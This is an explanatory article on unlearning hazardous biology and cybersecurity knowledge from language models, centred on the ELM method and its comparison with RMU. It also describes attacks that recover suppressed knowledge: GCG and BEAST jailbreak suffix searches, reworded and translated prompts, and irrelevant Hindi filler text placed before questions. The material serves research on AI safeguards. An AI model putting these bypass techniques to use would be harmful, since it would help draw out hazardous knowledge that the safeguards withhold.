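# Does hazardous knowledge return after a language model is trained to imitate its own ignorance?

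## What is hazardous-knowledge unlearning, and what counts as recovery?

Hazardous-knowledge unlearning is further training that aims to make a language model unable to supply information on a dangerous subject, such as virus engineering or cyberattack methods, while preserving its other abilities. Language models learn from enormous collections of web text, and it is hard to filter out every dangerous passage beforehand. Developers usually train the finished model to refuse harmful requests, but people get around refusals with jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into answering anyway. Unlearning could offer more protection than refusal because, as Li, Pan and colleagues argued in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a jailbreak is of little use to an attacker if the model lacks the knowledge.

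Showing that a model has lost hazardous knowledge is harder than showing that it has stopped producing it. This is true for every unlearning method, including Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues, 2024) introduced ELM, which trains a model to imitate what it writes when it presents itself as a novice.

### How a language model holds knowledge

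A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of a whole text of *n* tokens is the product of these steps:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The software generates text by picking a next token according to the probabilities, appending it and repeating. This process uses no list of facts from which an engineer could delete an entry. A model contains the fact that Paris is the capital of France in the sense that it gives "Paris" a high probability after "The capital of France is". That tendency comes from the model's weights, billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts to make the tokens that actually come next in the training text more probable.

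Fine-tuning continues this kind of training from the finished model, on a smaller and more deliberately chosen set of text, and can change every weight. A method that takes less compute is to freeze the original weights and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it has 65,536, or about 0.4% as many. Researchers use adapters both to make a model unlearn a subject and to try to restore what it unlearned.

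A language model passes the incoming tokens through a stack of layers to produce the final probabilities. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, and these lists are called the model's internal activations. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed while the model runs, the activations change with the text. Anyone who has a copy of the model can read the activations, or alter them partway through a run and see how the output changes.

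### Forget sets and retain sets

The strict definition of unlearning refers to a model that nobody has trained. Let D be all the training data, D_f the part to forget, and A(D) the model that training on D produces. An unlearning procedure U should then satisfy

U(D, D_f, A(D)) ≈ A(D without D_f)

The edited model should behave like one that never saw the offending data. In their survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Sree Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) note that retraining a large model to meet this standard exactly costs too much to be practical. Developers instead approximate it with a forget set, which holds documents on the subject they want to erase, and a retain set, which holds documents on which the model's behavior should not change.

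Li and colleagues built the forget sets that most later work uses. They made the biology set from research papers on PubMed, a database of biomedical literature, and included the papers their question writers had used. They made the cybersecurity set from passages on the code-sharing site GitHub. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports 24,453 documents in the biology set. Hugging Face's *WMDP Benchmark* page, where researchers can request the cybersecurity set, lists about 1,000 entries for it. Neither set contains any of the test questions, so a method has to generalise from a sample of documents to a whole subject.

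Li and colleagues' method worked better with largely unrelated Wikipedia text as the retain set than with the biology papers they had collected to preserve ordinary biology knowledge. Retain documents too similar to the forget set risked teaching the model the erased material again.

### WMDP and MMLU

The standard test of erasure is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), also from Li and colleagues. It has 1,273 questions on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry, each with four options, so guessing scores 25%. Unlearning studies mostly use the biology and cybersecurity questions. Li and colleagues left chemistry out of their own unlearning experiments because they were unsure the gain in safety would justify the loss of general ability.

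The questions are a proxy for hazardous knowledge because a public list of truly dangerous questions would itself be dangerous. The writers instead asked about precursors, neighbours and components of that knowledge, and at least two experts from different organisations checked each question. Li and colleagues also withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Zephyr-7B, a small open chat model, scored about as well on those as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. This is decent evidence that the proxy works, though 122 questions allow only a coarse comparison.

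The scoring software presents the question with its options and compares the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens A, B, C and D. The most probable letter counts as the answer, so the model does not need to write one.

A model that unlearning had broken entirely would also score 25% on WMDP, so researchers also test general ability with MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects from law to physics. A good method lowers the WMDP score and leaves the MMLU score unchanged. But the MMLU average can hide large losses in individual subjects. When Li and colleagues applied unlearning for biology and cybersecurity to Zephyr-7B, its overall MMLU score fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%, but its virology score fell from 52.4% to 25.9%, about what guessing would score, and its computer security score fell from 65% to 45%.

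Li and colleagues hold that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a high score does not make a model dangerous, since it may be unable to combine facts into a workable plan. O'Brien and colleagues likewise treat the biology questions as a test of factual knowledge, and point out that real capability may also depend on interpreting images or using tools. The benchmark is also becoming easy for models. GPT-4 scored 82.2% on the biology part in 2024, and Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model that Gandikota and colleagues tested, scored 82.7%. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons* rates a much harder virology test as more informative. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on that test in their own specialities. These limitations matter less for unlearning research, because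 WMDP tests factual knowledge and the aim there is to find out whether a model still has facts it once had.

The benchmark is an imperfect test of hazardous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part. On 405 of the 1,273 questions, nearly a third, three other language models could pick the right answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. A model that knows no virology might therefore score well above 25% by using such shortcuts. A model that scores 25% or 30% after unlearning has apparently stopped using the shortcuts as well, which is not quite what we would expect from ignorance of the subject alone.

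### RMU, the usual comparison

Most studies compare new methods with Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which Li and colleagues published alongside the benchmark. RMU works on activations at one chosen layer. Write h(t) for the activations at token t in the model under training and h₀(t) for those in a frozen copy of the original. Training then minimises

average over forget set of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain set of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²

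The vector u is a random direction fixed at the start, and c sets how far along u the target for the activations lies. The coefficient α sets the relative weight of the two terms. Training changes the weights of only three layers. On hazardous text, the first term pushes the activations towards this large, meaningless target, so the later layers can do little with them. On harmless text, the second term keeps the activations near their original values.

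In Li and colleagues' tests, RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's score from 63.7% to 31.2% on WMDP biology and from 44.0% to 28.2% on cybersecurity. It did less well when Gandikota and colleagues applied it to Llama-3-8B. The biology score fell only from 71.2% to 49.4%, and MMLU dropped by 22 points. Such comparisons depend on how carefully researchers tune a rival's method.

In the first release of their paper, Li and colleagues proposed CUT, a predecessor of RMU that steered activations on hazardous text towards a "novice-like" direction. Further experiments showed that the choice of direction didn't matter. CUT worked because it made the activations larger, and a random direction worked equally well, so the team replaced the novice direction with a random one in RMU. ELM also tries to make the model resemble a novice, but through its output probabilities.

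### Suppression, removal and access

Unlearning can lower a model's score by suppression, which leaves the knowledge in the weights but keeps the model from expressing it, or by removal, which takes the knowledge out of the weights. Sree Shankar and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which the internal traces of the knowledge weaken but don't disappear. They judge that hazardous knowledge must be truly forgotten, but they found no method in their survey that reliably achieves this.

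A low benchmark score cannot show whether knowledge has been erased or only suppressed. As a control in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) trained Zephyr-7B to refuse questions on WMDP's subjects. They used direct preference optimization, a standard technique that raises the probability of preferred replies over rejected ones. Refusal training isn't meant to erase knowledge, yet the biology score fell from 64.4% to 27.9%, slightly lower than the 29.9% they measured for RMU.

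Ordinary refusal training does not have this effect. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two standard chat models the WMDP questions both with the options and as open questions. Llama-3.1-8B refused about one open question in ten, and Qwen3-8B far fewer. When given the options and told to reply with a single letter, the models almost never refused, and they answered the questions they had refused in open form about as accurately as the others. So WMDP measures knowledge that a model would decline to share in conversation, and a high score is poor evidence of how the model responds to open questions. But the control by Łucki and colleagues shows that refusal training on the benchmark's own subjects can lower the score.

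Łucki and colleagues therefore propose a stricter criterion, under which unlearning has failed if anyone can regain substantial accuracy without changing the weights, or by training on data that carries little or no information about the erased subject. The reasoning is that if the attacker did not supply the knowledge, the model must still have had it.

How much this matters in practice depends on what an attacker can do with the model:

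| Access | What an attacker can do | What the provider can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Send text and read the output, sometimes with token probabilities | Monitor and filter requests, close accounts |
| Fine-tuning through a service | Also upload training examples and query the resulting model | Screen the examples, unlearn again before serving the model |
| Full weights | Read and alter activations, change any weight, train on any text | Nothing, for copies already downloaded |

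Suppression may be good enough against someone who can only prompt the model, provided that no prompt gets past it. Li and colleagues designed RMU for this setting. They set fine-tuning aside, arguing that a company that keeps its weights private can always repeat the unlearning just before it serves a model. That argument is reasonable, but the company must then repeat the procedure on every customer's version and trust the result each time.

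O'Brien and colleagues say the defining difficulty of open-weight models is that anyone downstream can modify them at will, and no developer can recall the copies. Suppressing hazardous knowledge in such a model therefore works only until somebody finds out how to lift the suppression. Removing the knowledge would force an attacker to find the material and teach it to the model again, which is slower but still possible.

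Sree Shankar and colleagues use the security terms black-box, grey-box and white-box for similar levels of attacker access. A black-box attacker can only send prompts, and a white-box attacker has the full weights. Their grey-box attacker knows the model's design or the unlearning procedure and can retrain the model on small datasets, which is similar but not identical to being a customer of a fine-tuning service.

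### Measuring recovery

Recovery is a rise in the model's score on the erased subject after an attack, towards the score it had before unlearning. Raw scores are awkward to compare, because models start from different heights and methods push them down by different amounts. A more useful figure is the share of the lost ground that the attack wins back:

share recovered = (score after attack − score after unlearning) ÷ (original score − score after unlearning)

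If a hypothetical model scores 65% at first, 30% after unlearning and 51% after an attack, the attack has regained 21 of the 35 lost points, a share of 60%. A share of zero means the attack regained nothing, and a share above 100% means the model scores higher on the subject than it did before unlearning.

The recovered share is less reliable when the gap it is divided by is small. In Li and colleagues' results for RMU on Zephyr-7B, the gap is 32.5 points for biology and 15.8 for cybersecurity, so a chance variation of three points shifts the recovered share by 9 percentage points in biology and 19 in cybersecurity. Łucki and colleagues lead with their biology results for this reason. The formula also does not distinguish between an attack that uncovered old knowledge and one that taught it again. Which of these happened depends on what the attacker's data contained.

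Test-taking shortcuts can also inflate measured recovery. If an attack on the invented model restored only the habit of choosing the longest option, and no biology, the score would still rise to about 46%, and the formula would count nearly half of the lost knowledge as recovered. O'Brien and colleagues offer two remedies for the biology part. One is a subset of 868 questions that leaves out those the three models could guess from the options. The other, with 1,076 questions, never shows the options together and measures the probability the model gives each answer separately, so the model cannot compare their lengths.

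## How does self-conditioned unlearning make a model imitate a novice?

Self-conditioned unlearning trains a language model to match the predictions it makes when prompted to be ignorant of a subject. A frozen copy of the original model reads a passage from the forget set after a novice prefix, a short text that describes the author as knowing nothing about the subject. The model being trained reads the same passage without the prefix and learns to match the copy's predictions. If this works, the model comes to write about the subject as if the prefix were always there. The method doesn't require corrected answers or a separate, more ignorant model.

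ELM, which Gandikota and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, also uses an expert prefix, which describes the author as knowing a great deal. The method pushes the model towards the novice's predictions and away from the expert's. Pushing away from the expert's predictions can move the target far from anything a novice would write.

### From a prefix to a training target

A language model gives P(X | c), the probability of a text X after a prefix c. Gandikota and colleagues treat the prefix as a class label, so P(c | X) is the probability that X belongs to that class, and the language model can serve as a classifier. If c describes the author as an expert in bioweapons, P(c | X) should be high for passages that only an expert would write. Gandikota and colleagues call this introspective classification, but it uses only the model's ordinary next-token probabilities and doesn't involve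 asking the model for a judgment.

Bayes' rule links the two quantities:

P(c | X) = P(X | c) × P(c) ÷ P(X)

Write c₊ for the novice prefix and c₋ for the expert prefix. Dividing the rule for one by the rule for the other gives

P(c₊ | X) ÷ P(c₋ | X) = [P(X | c₊) ÷ P(X | c₋)] × [P(c₊) ÷ P(c₋)]

P(X) has cancelled. The last bracket is the same for every text, so it drops out when the probabilities are scaled to sum to 1. What remains is a ratio that anyone with the model can compute by running it twice, once with each prefix. ELM multiplies the original probability by this ratio, raised to a strength η (eta):

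P_target(X) ∝ P(X) × [P(X | c₊) ÷ P(X | c₋)]^η

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". When η = 0, the target is the original distribution. Increasing η shifts probability toward text that fits the novice prefix better than the expert prefix.

During training, the software applies the formula to the next token at each position in a passage. In logarithms, the formula is log P + η × (log P₊ − log P₋), where P₊ and P₋ are the novice-prompted and expert-prompted probabilities. This only approximates applying the formula to whole texts, because the software rescales the probabilities separately at each position.

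The expert prefix starts with "You are an expert in", followed by keywords for the subject. For the other prefix, Gandikota and colleagues suggest on their project page either a novice in bioweapons or an expert in biology. These roles are quite different, since an expert in biology would answer many related questions well. The mathematics works for either, and "novice" is best read as the typical choice.

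The formula comes from classifier-free guidance, a technique for making image generators follow a prompt more closely. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) carried it over to language models, reweighting their output as

P(X) × [P(X | c) ÷ P(X)]^γ

With γ = 1, this is P(X | c), the ordinary response to the prompt. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes how, in diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator, a γ above 1 makes the output follow the prompt more strongly but typically reduces diversity.

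Guidance normally adjusts a model's output each time it runs, while ELM trains the model's weights to reproduce the reweighted distribution. ELM also divides by the expert-prompted probability, P₋, where ordinary guidance divides by the unprompted probability, P. Setting γ = 1 in ordinary guidance therefore gives the plain novice distribution, while setting η = 1 in ELM gives that distribution multiplied by P ÷ P₋, which further lowers the probability of tokens an expert would favour.

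### A three-token example

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, where A is the correct technical term, B is an everyday word and C is something vaguer. After a technical sentence, the original model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, respectively.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| With expert prefix | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| With novice prefix | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
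| Novice ÷ expert | 0.375 | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| Target, η = 1 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Target, η = 5 | below 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Target, η = 10 | below 0.001 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Target, η = 50 | below 0.001 | below 0.001 | above 0.999 |

For η = 1, multiplying the first row by the fourth gives 0.225, 1.0 and 0.4. Dividing each by their sum, 1.625, gives about 0.14, 0.62 and 0.25. Even at this mild setting, the ELM target makes the technical term less likely than the plain novice distribution does, at about one time in seven instead of three in ten.

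At η of about 6, C overtakes B because C has the highest ratio, and only the ratio matters when the exponent is large enough. C is otherwise a poor choice, since the original model gives it 10% and the novice-prompted model only 20%.

### What η = 500 does to the target

Gandikota and colleagues settled on η = 500, which gives B a probability of around 10⁻³⁹ in the example. Taken literally, the formula picks the token whose probability rises by the largest factor when the novice prefix replaces the expert one.

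This rule is risky with a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, most of which make no sense at any given point. Suppose a sensible word has a probability of 60% in the original model, 50% in the expert-prompted model and 90% in the novice-prompted model, giving a novice-to-expert ratio of 1.8. A nonsense token has a probability of one in a million in the original and expert-prompted models and two in a million in the novice-prompted model, so its ratio is 2. At η = 1 the nonsense token remains negligible, but at η = 500 it becomes about 10¹⁷ times more probable than the sensible word. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) counters this problem by using guidance with a cut-off that excludes tokens that were improbable to begin with. ELM's published formula has no cut-off.

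Such a high exponent might work because the ratios are all within a fraction of a percent of 1. The biology passages in the forget set come from research papers, and after a few technical sentences, a statement about the author may hardly affect what the model predicts next. A large exponent would then turn a faint preference into a usable one, since 1.001 to the power of 500 is only about 1.65. However, the ratios would have to be close together for nearly every token, including improbable ones, which seems unlikely.

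The number is not a misprint, since Ashuach, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *CRISP*, searched values of η from 500 to 10,000 when they ran ELM as a comparison for their own method. Gandikota and colleagues also found that lower values weakened both the erasure and the side effects on general ability. But the software may do things the formula doesn't show. Clipping or rescaling the log-probabilities before applying η, for example, would change the target a great deal at this strength.

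So the target at η = 500 is better described as an anti-expert than as a novice. The trained model may not fully match this target, because ELM changes only a small part of the network and other terms in the training objective oppose the erasure.

### The three losses

A loss is a number that training tries to make small. All three of ELM's losses use cross-entropy, which compares the model's probabilities q with a target p:

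CE = −Σ p(token) × log q(token)

For a fixed target, cross-entropy is lowest when q equals p. When the target puts nearly all its probability on one token, as it probably often does at η = 500, minimising cross-entropy amounts to ordinary training with that token as the right answer.

The erase loss compares the model under training with P_target on passages from the forget set. The retain loss compares it with the unmodified original model on passages from the retain set. The fluency loss trains the model on synthetic continuations of forget-set prompts, so that it still writes readable text when the subject comes up. Training minimises a weighted sum:

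L = λ₁ × L_erase + λ₂ × L_retain + λ₃ × L_fluency

Gandikota and colleagues match each loss to a goal. Innocence means scoring low on the erased subject, specificity means keeping abilities elsewhere, and seamlessness means writing fluently about the erased subject. The fluency loss is optional, and they recommend it for smaller models.

Unlike RMU, ELM specifies only what the model should output and leaves training to find the internal changes that produce it.

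### Settings

The forget data consisted of 5,000 biology passages and 1,000 cybersecurity passages, each at most 700 characters long. Gandikota and colleagues trained rank-4 adapters on the attention and feed-forward parts of layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr-7B. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and earlier research had located much of a model's factual knowledge in the feed-forward parts. Adapters worked better on early layers than on late ones, and low-rank adapters erased about as well as high-rank ones.

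This is a very small edit. The released adapter for Zephyr-7B is about 5 megabytes, which corresponds to some 1.3 million parameters, or about 0.02% of the model. The Llama 3 adapter is 64 times as large, so it must have a much higher rank or cover more of the network.

Other teams' ELM models can differ more. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) used rank-64 adapters and an erase weight six times the retain weight, partly so that unlearning would progress gradually across eight saved versions. A result for "ELM" may therefore come from a model trained rather differently.

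Gandikota and colleagues also tested versions of the model saved during training. The WMDP scores dropped suddenly around the halfway point and then fell slowly. Biology scores took longer to fall than cybersecurity scores.

### How much ELM lowers the scores

Gandikota and colleagues report these scores, in percent, before and after unlearning:

| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU |
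|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6 → 28.7 | 44.3 → 26.4 | 59.7 → 55.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 71.2 → 33.3 | 45.3 → 26.6 | 62.1 → 57.2 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 → 33.1 | 61.8 → 27.1 | 80.8 → 78.4 |
| Llama3-70B | 82.4 → 33.7 | 54.8 → 28.2 | 77.7 → 75.2 |

The results are most impressive for the two largest models. They started with far more biology knowledge but ended with scores close to those of the 8-billion-parameter models, and they lost only about 2.5 points on MMLU. Gandikota and colleagues describe all the results as near random, which is fair for cybersecurity but slightly generous for biology, where the final scores are 4 to 9 points above guessing. With 1,273 questions, chance would typically move a score by only 1.3 points. The excess could come from leftover knowledge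 or from test-taking shortcuts.

ELM also reduced knowledge of a harmless subject. On a multiple-choice quiz about the Harry Potter novels, Llama-2-7B Chat's score fell from 66.4% to 38.3%, while its MMLU score fell from 47.0% to 45.3%. Gandikota and colleagues also report that their models resisted automated prompt attacks, that probes of the internal activations found little of the erased knowledge, and that fine-tuning on the forget set restored only part of the lost score.

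Other teams have had more trouble with ELM. In *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried many settings and averaged the results of the three that best balanced forgetting and general ability. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, ELM lowered the biology score from 67.5% to 32.3%, but it also lowered MMLU from 59.6% to 50.0% and the college biology part of MMLU from 72.9% to 46.3%. On Llama3-8B-Instruct, the biology score fell only from 71.0% to 56.7%.

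The original paper reports 32.2% for ELM on that last model and 46.2% for RMU. Zhu and colleagues got 27.8% with RMU, so the two teams rank the methods in opposite orders. Part of the gap may come from how Zhu and colleagues selected settings, which favors runs that do little damage even if they also erase little. But RMU did much better under the same rule. Each method seems easy to tune badly on Llama 3.

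Ashuach and colleagues tuned each method on half of the WMDP questions and tested it on the other half. ELM lowered Llama-3.1-8B's biology score from 68.3% to 41.4% and its MMLU score by nearly 6 points. Google's smaller Gemma-2-2B fell to 27.8% in biology but lost more than 10 points on MMLU. Ashuach and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had less reason to tune ELM well. Zhu and colleagues had no such incentive, because they used both ELM and RMU to compare forget sets. Still, ELM's reported combination of deep erasure and small side effects seems harder to reproduce than the table above suggests.

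### What each part contributes

Gandikota and colleagues removed or replaced parts of the objective on Zephyr-7B to see what each one did:

| Training | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU | Reverse perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full ELM | 29.7 | 27.2 | 56.6 | 11.0 |
| No erase loss | 64.8 | 42.7 | 58.0 | 2.7 |
| No retain loss | 24.3 | 25.8 | 23.6 | 22.0 |
| No fluency loss | 27.6 | 26.4 | 55.7 | 29.8 |
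| Random erase target | 57.9 | 28.7 | 57.8 | 10.9 |
| Random fluency text | 29.8 | 30.0 | 56.6 | 13.1 |

Reverse perplexity measures fluency by how well a different language model predicts what the unlearned model writes about the erased subject. A value of 11 means that predicting each token is about as uncertain as an even choice among 11 tokens. High values suggest garbled text. Low values are harder to interpret, because dull or repetitive text is also easy to predict. Llama3-8B's value fell from 9.1 to 4.5 after virology was erased, but it is unlikely that unlearning improved its writing on the subject.

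Without the retain loss, the model scored at guessing level on MMLU. In a more informative test of imitation, Gandikota and colleagues replaced the novice-to-expert target with random values and kept the rest of the method. The cybersecurity score fell almost as far as under full ELM, but the biology score fell by only 6.5 points, compared with 34.7 under the real target. So the contrast between the two prefixes adds something beyond disruption in biology, while disruption seems to account for most of the effect in cybersecurity.

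By contrast, Li and colleagues found when developing RMU that a random direction worked as well as a novice-like one. The two experiments aren't strictly comparable, because RMU's random vector acts on activations and ELM's on output probabilities. Random targets might also do better with settings tuned for them.

Low-rank adapters limited the damage to the model's general abilities. When Gandikota and colleagues trained the chosen layers of Zephyr-7B directly, the biology score fell to 25.4%, lower than with adapters. But MMLU dropped to 45.2%, and the score on MT-Bench, which rates chat replies out of 10, fell from 7.3 to 3.4. With adapters, the model scored 56.6% on MMLU and 7.1 on MT-Bench.

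### Teaching the model to change the subject

When trained without the fluency loss, Zephyr-7B answered a question about viruses with rows of dots, which a novice would not do. This is roughly what one would expect if the erase target often puts high probability on odd tokens with extreme ratios. It is also why smaller models need the extra fluency training.

To produce the training text for the fluency loss, Gandikota and colleagues take a prompt from the forget set and append a remark, in varying words, that the concept is harmful and that it would be better to talk about something more fun. The original model then continues the text, while the ELM formula reweights its probabilities to steer it away from the erased subject. The formula treats only the original prompt as harmful context. It treats the newly generated tokens as acceptable text to build on, which keeps the continuation coherent.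 The model being trained then reads the whole sequence, and the loss applies to the new tokens.

The stated goal is a model that behaves as if it had never met the concept. The training text instead teaches the model to recognise the concept as harmful, which it could not do if it had never met it. Gandikota and colleagues say that this step makes the model acknowledge the concept and suggest another topic, and that developers can change this behavior by changing the wording. In one of their samples, the model responds to a question about vaccine development with a confused half-sentence on alphaviruses, a remark that the topic sounds too dangerous, and an offer to talk about alpha dogs. A person who knew nothing about viruses would more likely guess or admit to not knowing.

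Other samples look like almost literal imitations of a novice. Asked about a viral protein, the model rambled about computer viruses and video games and twice mentioned "the novice". Asked about a hacking tool, it produced a monologue by a self-described rubbish coder. A prefix containing "novice" makes that word more probable, so we would expect the formula to favour it. In these cases the model seems to have learned the prefix's vocabulary and manner along with the novice's ignorance.

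Ashuach and colleagues criticize ELM for abruptly redirecting the conversation even when the question is harmless. They had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the fluency of replies from 0 to 2, using 100 prompts per subject that ranged from general topics such as genetics to ones closer to the erased material. After biology unlearning, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.25 with ELM and 0.56 with RMU, compared with 1.24 for the original model. After cybersecurity unlearning, ELM scored higher than RMU, 0.99 to 0.68. The biology result contradicts the reverse perplexity results for Zephyr-7B, where ELM does much better than RMU.

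A model trained with ELM changes the subject, which resembles refusal, the explicit target of *DUET* (2026), a later method that also trains on a prompted copy of the model. But changing the subject does not explain ELM's low test scores. When Zephyr-7B was trained without the erase loss but with the fluency training, it still scored 64.8% on biology, no lower than the original model. It scored 27.6% when only the fluency training was removed, so the drop in multiple-choice scores comes from the erase loss's novice-to-expert target.

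The fluency loss may even hinder unlearning. Llama3-8B scored 28% on biology without it and 37% with it at the standard weight, though scores did not follow a smooth trend at higher weights. Larger models can do without it. Trained with λ₃ = 0, Qwen2.5-32B scored 32.7% on biology and Llama3-70B 32.1%, both slightly lower than with the fluency loss, and their reverse perplexity hardly changed. These two models are the clearest examples of imitated ignorance in the paper, because nothing in their training encouraged changing the subject.

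## Can adversarial prompts bring the knowledge back?

Gandikota and colleagues attacked ELM with two programs that search automatically for jailbreaks, and both failed. The better known is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which looks for a suffix, a string of tokens to add after a harmful request, that makes the model start to comply. The attacker chooses a target y, usually the opening words of a cooperative answer, and the program searches for the suffix s that minimises

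−log P(y | request + s)

GCG begins with an arbitrary suffix and uses the model's gradients to estimate which token swaps would make the target more probable. It tries a batch of swaps, keeps the best and repeats. The finished suffix usually looks like gibberish. The search needs the model's weights, but anyone can paste the result into a prompt. The second program, BEAST, also searches for text that makes the target more probable, but it doesn't use gradients and takes much less computing time.

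Gandikota and colleagues removed the answer options from WMDP questions, so the model had to write its own answer, and searched for prompt suffixes that would draw out the hazardous knowledge. The search succeeded on the original models within 200 steps, but found no suffix that worked on ELM after more than 5,000. In one sample, ELM responded to a question about influenza with an advertisement for an essay-writing service. BEAST, another attack, did no better, and ELM responded to a question about a browser exploit with a sentence about sample means.

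These failures are weaker evidence than the step counts suggest. Gandikota and colleagues show only one or two prompts for each attack and give no success rate. Even if an attack fails on five out of five prompts, its true success rate could still be as high as 45% at 95% confidence, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05.

The result also depends on GCG's target, the opening words of a cooperative answer, which contain no biology. ELM's fluency training teaches smaller models to change the subject, which makes any cooperative opening improbable whether or not the model knows the answer. GCG may therefore have tested that habit more than knowledge. In the same experiments, RMU and another unlearning method, RepNoise, also resisted GCG, but a modified version of the attack later succeeded against RMU.

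### Irrelevant text before the question

Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, tried much simpler prompts that need no search. They assumed an attacker who can send prompts, read the replies and token probabilities, and guess which subject the developer erased. They tested eight unlearning methods across three model families (Zephyr, Mistral and Llama 3), but tested only ELM and RMU in more than one family.

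They used Claude 3.5 Haiku to rewrite the WMDP biology questions as conversations or poems, remove technical terms or replace them with variables, and translate the questions into about ten languages. In other runs, they left the questions unchanged and put irrelevant English, Latin or Hindi text before them.

Most of the rewordings hardly affected ELM. On Zephyr-7B it scored 30.2% on the unmodified questions and between 28% and 36% on the rewritten and translated ones. English and Latin filler raised the score to between 35% and 40%. Hindi filler raised it to 57.3%, against 66.5% for the original model. The share recovered is therefore

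(57.3 − 30.2) ÷ (66.5 − 30.2) = 27.1 ÷ 36.3 ≈ 75%

A second set of results in the same paper gives 55.1% for the same attack, which would make the share 69%. With either figure, ELM fails Łucki and colleagues' criterion on this model, because the filler was placeholder prose with no biology in it, so the recovered knowledge must already have been in the weights.

The effect also appeared in the other ELM models. The table takes the original scores for Llama 3 and Mistral from Gandikota and colleagues.

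| ELM model | Unmodified question | With Hindi filler | Original model | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 30.2 | 57.3 | 66.5 | 75% |
| Llama-3-8B | 34.5 | 59.2 | 71.2 | 67% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 33.0 | 53.7 | 71.3 | 54% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, separate release | 32.5 | 54.7 | 71.3 | 57% |
| Mistral-7B | 28.9 | 47.2 | 67.6 | 47% |

The two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct come from different releases, so the weakness is unlikely to be an accident of one training run.

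Some of the recovery could be test-taking skill. Mistral-7B's 47.2% is barely above the 46% that comes from always choosing the longest option. The Zephyr and Llama 3 models score 8 to 13 points above that 46%, so they must have regained something else. But Jang and colleagues scored the full question set, including questions where the longest option is correct, so the shares in the table may overstate how much biology knowledge returned.

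None of the other seven methods showed a comparable rise. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the largest change with Hindi filler was just under 4 points, for TAR, a method designed to resist tampering. RMU's score on Zephyr-7B fell slightly. Some of this robustness may be due to damage from unlearning, as Jang and colleagues acknowledge. The RepNoise model, for example, scored only 37% on a 100-question version of MMLU, compared with 58% for ELM, and a badly damaged model has less knowledge to recover. But two methods, PullBack & proJect and Representation Rerouting, scored 61% and 59% on that test and still didn't respond to the filler. So irrelevant text doesn't bring knowledge back in unlearned models generally, and ELM is particularly vulnerable to it.

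### Whether ELM's low score is a formatting problem

An unlearned model could get a low score because it stops replying with a letter. Doshi and Stickland, whose prompting tests Jang and colleagues built on, had suggested that unlearning might mainly suppress knowledge at the output in ways like this. To check, Jang and colleagues scored each question twice. The output score counts an answer only if the model's next token is A, B, C or D. The logit score follows the usual WMDP procedure and takes the most probable of the four letters as the answer. A model that retained the knowledge but didn't reply with a letter would have a low output score and a high logit score.

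After ELM was applied, Zephyr-7B gave a valid letter for 94% of the unmodified questions, and about 30% of those answers were correct. Its logit score was also 30%, so its low score isn't a formatting artefact.

The RMU model reached nearly the same overall accuracy in a different way. It gave a valid letter only 37% of the time, and it got 39% of those questions right. On the rest, its most probable letter was correct 25% of the time, the rate expected from guessing. Weighting the two groups gives 0.37 × 39 + 0.63 × 25, or about 30%. RMU may have disrupted some questions much more than others, so the model kept some knowledge on the same questions it could still answer with a valid letter.

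### Why irrelevant text might work

Jang and colleagues leave the cause to future work. They suggest only that the way the software splits text into tokens might disrupt the learned suppression. The explanations below are therefore hypotheses, though some fit the evidence better than others.

The most plausible explanation is that ELM taught the models to react to surface features of the input. Its forget texts are short English excerpts, usually on topic from the first line. The adapters may have learned to suppress expert answers when the input resembles those excerpts, and a question at the end of a page of unrelated prose does not resemble them.

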